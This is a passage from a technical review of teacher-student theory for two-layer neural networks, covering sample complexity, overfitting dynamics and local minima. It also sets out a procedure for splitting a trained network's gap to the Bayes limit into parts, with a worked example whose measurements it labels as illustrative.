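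The number of steps, $T$, has to be right. After too few steps, noise still dominates the weights, and avoiding this takes more than about $d^{1+1/T}$ samples. With too many steps, all units collapse onto the strongest direction and lose the weaker ones. If $\chi$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest of the target's eigenvalues, preventing the collapse takes about $d\,\chi^{2T}$ samples, up to logarithms. A single step therefore needs on the order of $d^2$ samples. The best choice is $T$ of order $\sqrt{\ln d/\ln\chi}$, and the sample size is then

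$$n\approx C\,\chi^2(\ln d)^2\;d\;e^{2\sqrt{\ln\chi\,\ln d}} .$$

The exponential factor grows more slowly than any power of $d$ but faster than any power of $\ln d$. At $d=10{,}000$ and $\chi=2$, it is about 156. The constant $C$ is unknown, so the theorem shows how the required sample size grows with $d$ but cannot be used to calculate it for a particular network.

The method also needs a loss for which $M$ contains every direction of the target. Zhang and colleagues show this with a target that is the sum of two fourth-degree Hermite polynomials, each in its own direction. With squared error, the averages that make up $M$ cancel, and a student with four hidden units learned nothing even at $n=80d$. With the Huber loss, the student found a direction from about $n=20d$. The theorem does not cover odd targets, such as committees of tanh units, with either loss, because the average of $M$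 is zero for them.

### Learning early, overfitting late

Once a student can learn the right directions, the stopping time decides how much of the label noise it fits as well. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyse gradient descent on both layers of a wide student when the number of samples per student weight, $n/(k_sd)$, is fixed. Most of their results are for a noisy target with a single easy direction. The student's output is

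$$f(x)=\frac1{k_s}\sum_{i=1}^{k_s}a_i\,\tilde\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

and all $a_i$ start at the same constant.

Let $t$ be the training time, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, in suitable units. While $t$ is of order one, the student learns the target's direction, and training and test error fall together. As $t$ grows towards $k_s$, the training error slowly falls while the test error stays roughly constant. When $t$ reaches order $k_s$, the student begins to fit the noise. Its training error goes to zero and its test error rises to that of a kernel method, so the student has unlearned the direction it had found.

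The delay comes from the readout weights. A network of this form can fit noise of variance $\Delta$ only if its readout weights $a_i$ have an average size of at least order $\sqrt{\Delta k_s}$, by a theorem of Bartlett. When the labels are pure noise, gradient descent increases these weights roughly like $t/\sqrt{k_s}$, so they reach this size at a time of order $k_s$. Wider students therefore overfit later, which leaves more time to stop training.

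A large initial readout removes this benefit. If the $a_i$ start at order $\sqrt{k_s}$, the student quickly learns the linear part of the target. Its hidden weights then change a lot, but only in directions unrelated to the target.

The theory replaces the network's errors on the training examples with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. Stochastic gradient descent on real networks with $d=200$ and $n=0.3\,k_sd$ followed the predicted curves well.

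In grokking the order is reversed, and the student fits the data before it learns. The order depends on the target. A student finds an easy direction before it has time to fit the noise, but it can find a hard one only after the first phase of training, when it has already fitted part of the data.

### Why matched students get stuck

With unlimited data, there is no noise to fit and the Bayes-optimal excess error is zero. Gradient descent can still fail because the loss has local minima.

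The main tool for studying this case dates from 1995, when Biehl and Schwarze, and Saad and Solla, described one-pass, or online, gradient descent by differential equations for the overlaps between hidden units. Goldt and co-workers proved in 2019 that these equations are exact for large $d$. In 2022, Veiga and co-workers, among others, extended them to different scalings of the learning rate. Online training cannot overfit, but it can need many more samples than training that reuses data.

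Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, use the same overlaps to classify the local minima for ReLU units when all readouts equal 1 and the teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal and of equal length. Training runs that fail end at a few distinct error levels. At each level, a certain number of student units point away from the teacher units they should match. The other units adjust to offset the resulting error, which cancels the gradient, so the misdirected units stay misdirected. Online gradient descent with a very small learning rate ends at the same minima.

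For a teacher with 17 hidden units, the share of 10,000 random starts that reached zero error was as follows.

| Student's hidden units | Readouts fixed | Readouts trained |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13% | 13% |
| 18 | 59% or 64% | 68% |
| 19 | 99.6% or 77.5% | 99.5% |

The first extra unit helps in every comparison. The benefit of the second is uncertain unless the student also trains its readouts, because the paper's two sets of results for fixed readouts differ most for 19 units.

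An extra unit helps because it makes some local minima unstable. If one adds an inactive unit to a stuck student and slightly perturbs the weights, the new unit starts to grow and the student escapes the minimum. With 17 units, 28% of runs ended with exactly one misdirected unit, compared with none of the runs with 18 units. But minima with two or more misdirected units remain, and about a fifth of the 18-unit runs ended in minima with two to four such units.

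### Teachers that are easier to match

How often a student succeeds also depends on the teacher's weights. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained students on three kinds of teachers with 2 to 16 hidden units and 2 to 16 inputs. The units' weight vectors pointed in directions as different as possible in the first kind, were random in the second, and lay within a narrow cone in the third. In almost all settings, students matched the teachers with dissimilar units most often and those with similar units least often. Success became rarer with more teacher units and more common with more inputs.

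In high dimension, random weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, so a random teacher with few hidden units is closer to the kind whose units are dissimilar. Failure rates from experiments with two or four inputs may therefore overstate the difficulty at $d=500$.

Sandbrink and colleagues found two ways training can get stuck. A ReLU unit with a bias can drift so far that all training inputs fall on one side of its kink, so that it is either zero or linear on all of them. The units can also all stay active but settle in a poor arrangement. An exact analysis of two ReLU units without biases, assuming unlimited data and readouts that are always optimal, gives an example of the second problem. There are no bad local minima if the teacher's two readouts have the same sign, but if they have opposite signs, both student units can align with the same teacher unit and leave the other unmatched. The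 larger the angle between the teacher's units, the fewer starting points lead to this arrangement.

Raising the learning rate of the readout or lowering that of the hidden biases made students succeed more often for all three kinds of teachers.

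## Measuring the gap between a trained network and the limit in an experiment

Comparing a trained network with a theoretical curve makes sense only if the teacher, the amount of data and the definition of error are the same for both. A few extra training runs can then show why the network misses the limit.

### The procedure

1. Decide what the student knows. For a student that has the teacher's hidden weights, use the limit for a known hidden layer. For a student that has to learn them, use the limit for an unknown one, which is higher. Giving a wide student the teacher's readout weights leaves the limit unchanged but affects training, so record this choice. With equal readouts, Barbier and colleagues found that Adam needed at least ten times as many updates to specialise when it also had to learn the readouts, although it could then reach a lower error. The limit depends only on the teacher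 and the data, so the student may have a different width or activation.

2. Choose the sample regime. Any real experiment has a value of both $\alpha$ and $\alpha_2$, and the number of samples per hidden weight, $n/(kd)$, shows which theory applies. With $d=k=500$ and $n=1000$ it is 0.004, which calls for the formula for the linear sample regime. A value of order one calls for the quadratic one. The quadratic regime is expensive, because doubling $d$ makes one pass through the data sixteen times as costly.

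3. Compute the theoretical curve. In the linear regime with an unknown hidden layer, this takes only $\rho$, $\varepsilon_r$ and a square root. For the quadratic regime, Maillard and colleagues have published code for the quadratic activation and Barbier and colleagues for general ones. With a general activation, keep both the non-specialised and the specialised solution, because training often ends near the first even where the limit is much lower. Also note the error of always predicting zero and twice the optimal excess error, which is what one posterior draw would achieve.

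4. Generate several teachers, each with its own training set. Published experiments mostly use between 10 and 30. With Gaussian readouts, the teacher's output variance is proportional to $\|a\|^2/k$, which varies between teachers by a relative amount of about $\sqrt{2/k}$, or 6% for $k=500$ and 14% for $k=100$. Barbier and colleagues reduce this variation by drawing many readout vectors, sorting each one and averaging them, so that every teacher has nearly the same set of readouts. For each teacher, generate 10,000 to 100,000 test inputs and store the teacher's noiseless outputs. If the prediction errors are roughly Gaussian, 10,000 inputs determine the mean squared error to about 1.4%.

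5. Test the pipeline, then train. In the linear regime, ridge regression with the best penalty should land on the limit. If it does not, the mistake is in the data or the formula, and training a network will not reveal it. In the quadratic regime, the message-passing algorithm GAMP-RIE can serve the same purpose. It should reach the limit for a quadratic activation and the non-specialised error for others. The table below lists published training settings to start from.

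6. Compare excess errors, measured against the teacher's noiseless outputs. If only noisy test labels are available, subtract $\Delta$. Compute the standard error from the variation between teachers, since a large test set says nothing about how typical one teacher is.

| Experiment | Optimiser | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, $d=500$, linear regime | Full-batch gradient descent | Learning rate 0.008, weight decay 0.1 |
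| Cui and colleagues, $d=30$, quadratic regime | Adam | Learning rate 0.003, batches of $n/3$, 2,000 epochs |
| Barbier and colleagues, quadratic regime | Adam | Learning rate 0.001 to 0.01, batches of $n/8$ to $n/4$, up to 300,000 updates, usually no weight decay |

Even closely related papers can define the error differently. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* defines it on noisy labels, unlike the later paper by Barbier and colleagues. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* also uses noisy labels, and divides the squared error by four for classification.

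### Splitting the gap into four parts

The optimal predictor averages over the posterior, whereas a trained network is a single solution. To measure what this costs, train the same student on the same data from two independent random starts. Let $E$ be the excess error of one run and $V$ half the mean squared difference between the two runs' test predictions. Averaging the predictions of $s$ runs then gives an expected error of

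$$E-V+\frac Vs .$$

So $V$ is the part of the gap due to using one solution, and $E-V$ is the error of a very large ensemble. Two runs per dataset are enough to estimate $V$, and averaging over ten runs is a useful check. For exact posterior draws, $V$ is half of $E$. Maillard and colleagues found the same ratio for gradient descent on noiseless quadratic networks.

The next part comes from wrong regularisation. One can estimate it by training with a range of weight decays, choosing the best on held-out data, and measuring how far $E-V$ falls. $V$ has to be measured again at the new weight decay, because a stronger penalty usually makes the runs more alike. The sizes of the two parts therefore depend on the order of the tests, which a report should state. The search needs to be repeated at each sample size, since the best weight decay can change sharply where hidden units begin to align with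 the teacher's.

Tuning the weight decay on held-out examples uses information about the teacher that the limit for $n$ samples does not count. One solution is to set aside some of the $n$ training examples for tuning. Another is to tune on separate teachers drawn from the same prior, then keep the weight decay fixed for the teachers used in the comparison. The second solution works well for large networks, where the best weight decay hardly varies from teacher to teacher.

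In a failed search, a better solution exists but training does not find it. An experiment can test for this by starting one run, the informed run, at the teacher's weights and comparing its final training objective, including weight decay, with that of the randomly started runs. If the informed run ends at a clearly lower objective, the search from random starts has failed.

Comparing only test errors can mislead, because with few samples per weight the informed run may retain much of the information about the teacher that its starting point contained. In the linear regime, tuned ridge regression is a safer comparison because it reaches the limit using only the data.

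The last part of the gap comes from finite size, and can be estimated by repeating the experiment at two or three values of $d$ with $k/d$ and either $n/d$ or $n/d^2$ fixed. If the deviation shrinks like $1/d$, the large-size error is approximately $2E(2d)-E(d)$, where $E(d)$ is the error at dimension $d$. A third value of $d$ shows whether this assumption is reasonable. The effect should be small in the linear regime. For ordinary least squares on the equivalent noisy linear target with Gaussian inputs, the exact error is $\varepsilon_r(n-1)/(n-d-1)$, which at $d=500$ and $n=1000$ is 0.1% above the large-size formula.

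Changing $d$ also helps separate finite-size effects from a failed search. A finite-size effect shrinks as $d$ grows, whereas with a fixed number of updates, a search that takes exponentially long leaves a larger gap in larger networks. Barbier and colleagues measured how many updates Adam needs to bring the test error below a threshold between the plateau and the limit. For ReLU teachers with equal readouts, an exponential in $d$ fitted these times much better than a power law, with a misfit ($\chi^2$) of 5.6 against 32 at a threshold of 0.008. For Gaussian readouts, the better fit depended on the threshold.

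A very small gap may also come from an approximation in the theory. In one test by Barbier and colleagues, using an activation with quadratic and cubic parts, the sampler settled about 1% away from the predicted overlap $R$. They could not tell whether finite size or an approximation in the theory was responsible. With such an activation, a gap of 1% is therefore too small to attribute to training.

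### Checking a posterior sampler

Where the formula for the limit has not been proved, sampling the posterior gives an independent estimate of the limit if the sampler has converged. For networks with $d$ between 150 and 200, Barbier and colleagues mostly used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets trajectory lengths automatically. They set the acceptance rate between 0.6 and 0.7, capped each trajectory at 127 or 255 steps, and typically discarded the first 5,000 to 8,000 iterations. These samplers need gradients, so they do not work for sign units, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

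The first step is to plot the test error against the iteration number. In a converged run, the error fluctuates around a constant value. If it stays exactly constant, the sampler is probably rejecting every proposal.

The next step is to run two chains on the same data from independent starts. If both chains sample the posterior, the mean squared difference between their predictions, $D_{12}$, should equal the mean squared difference between one chain's predictions and the teacher's, $D_{10}$. If $D_{12}$ and $D_{10}$ differ, the error of a predictor that averages over many such chains is still $D_{10}-D_{12}/2$, but no longer $D_{10}/2$. Barbier and colleagues needed an equivalent expression for binary hidden weights, where randomly started chains got stuck in states that failed this test.

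Chains stuck in a metastable state can also pass this test, so it is useful to compare random starts with informed ones. Reaching the same error and the same overlap with the teacher from both is good evidence of convergence. If the results differ, the simulation alone is not enough to determine which state gives the limit, and one has to compare the states' theoretical free entropies.

Agreement between theory and an informed run confirms the predicted error of a solution near the teacher. It does not show that a learner could find this solution, because the run starts inside the region that a learner would have to find. A barrier that stops randomly initialised runs from entering this region also stops the informed run from leaving it. Testing whether a learner can find the solution requires runs from random initialisations at several values of $d$.

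### Common errors

| Error | How it shows up | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise counted on one side only | The curves differ by $\Delta$ at every sample size | Measure the error against noiseless outputs |
| Different normalisation of weights or output | The excess errors differ by a constant factor, even without data | Compare the variance of the noiseless outputs with $\Delta_a\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$, after subtracting any mean |
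| Different normalisation of the penalty | The best penalty is off by a factor such as 2, $n$, $d$ or $k$ | Tune ridge regression and compare its penalty with the formula |
| Too few teachers | Both the network and ridge regression fall below the limit | Add teachers and look at the standard error |
| Information leaking from the teacher or test set | Only the network falls below the limit, and more teachers do not help | Generate new test inputs and remove informed starts |
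| Tuning on test data | The error rises on a new test set | Generate a final test set after all choices are fixed |

The comparison with ridge regression in the fourth and fifth rows applies to the linear regime. A valid method can have an error below the limit for some teachers, because the limit is an average over teachers. But when averaged over enough teachers, its error cannot be below the limit by more than the statistical error and the finite-size correction.

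Barbier and colleagues chose Adam's batch size according to how quickly the test error crossed a threshold. Tuning on test data in this way is reasonable for estimating the shortest training time, but it would give too optimistic an estimate of the lowest error a user could expect.

### A worked example with sign units

This example uses a teacher with sign units, $d=k=500$, $n=1000$, $\Delta_a=1$ and $\Delta=0.25$. At $\alpha=2$, the Bayes limit is 0.872 including noise, or 0.622 as an excess error. Gradient descent cannot train hidden sign units, so the student has 500 tanh units. The theoretical values are real, but all the measurements are invented for illustration.

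Suppose the student's raw error on noisy test labels, averaged over 25 teachers, is 1.130 with a standard error of 0.010. Subtracting $\Delta$ gives an excess error of 0.880, which is 1.41 times the limit of 0.622 and leaves a gap of 0.258. Someone who forgot to subtract the noise would get a ratio of 1.130/0.622 = 1.82, and might wrongly conclude, because this is close to 2, that training had produced something like a posterior draw.

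The experimenter checks the pipeline with ridge regression. The best penalty is 0.963 for inputs divided by $\sqrt d$, or about 481 for raw inputs when the software sums the squared errors. Suppose the measured error is 0.874 including noise, which agrees with the limit. If the experimenter had entered 0.963 for raw inputs, the penalty would have been 500 times too small and the expected error about 1.22, almost as high as with no penalty.

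The next step is to train from a second random start. The two runs' predictions have a mean squared difference of 0.160, so $V=0.080$ and a large ensemble would have an excess error of 0.800. Posterior draws would have $V=0.440$, half of 0.880, so these runs are much more alike than posterior draws.

Tuning the weight decay on separate teachers lowers the excess error of a single run to 0.665 and $V$ to 0.015, so the ensemble's excess error is 0.650. A run started at the teacher's hidden weights ends at the same training objective as runs started at random weights, so there is no sign that the random starts missed a lower value. Repeating the experiment at $d=250$ and $d=1000$, with $k=d$ and $n=2d$, changes the ensemble's error by less than its standard error.

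| Stage (illustrative measurements) | Excess error | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One run, original weight decay | 0.880 | |
| Average over many starts | 0.800 | 0.080 from using one solution |
| Average with tuned weight decay | 0.650 | 0.150 from wrong regularisation |
| Informed start and other values of $d$ | 0.650 | None detected |
| Bayes limit (theoretical) | 0.622 | 0.028 unexplained |

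Wrong regularisation accounts for 58% of the gap, so the first step is to tune the weight decay. After tuning, a single network is still 7% above the limit, and averaging over many starts would close only another 0.015 of the gap. The unexplained 0.028 could come from the student's limited width, which a run with 1,500 hidden units would test, or from using the same weight decay for both layers, which tuning the two separately would test.
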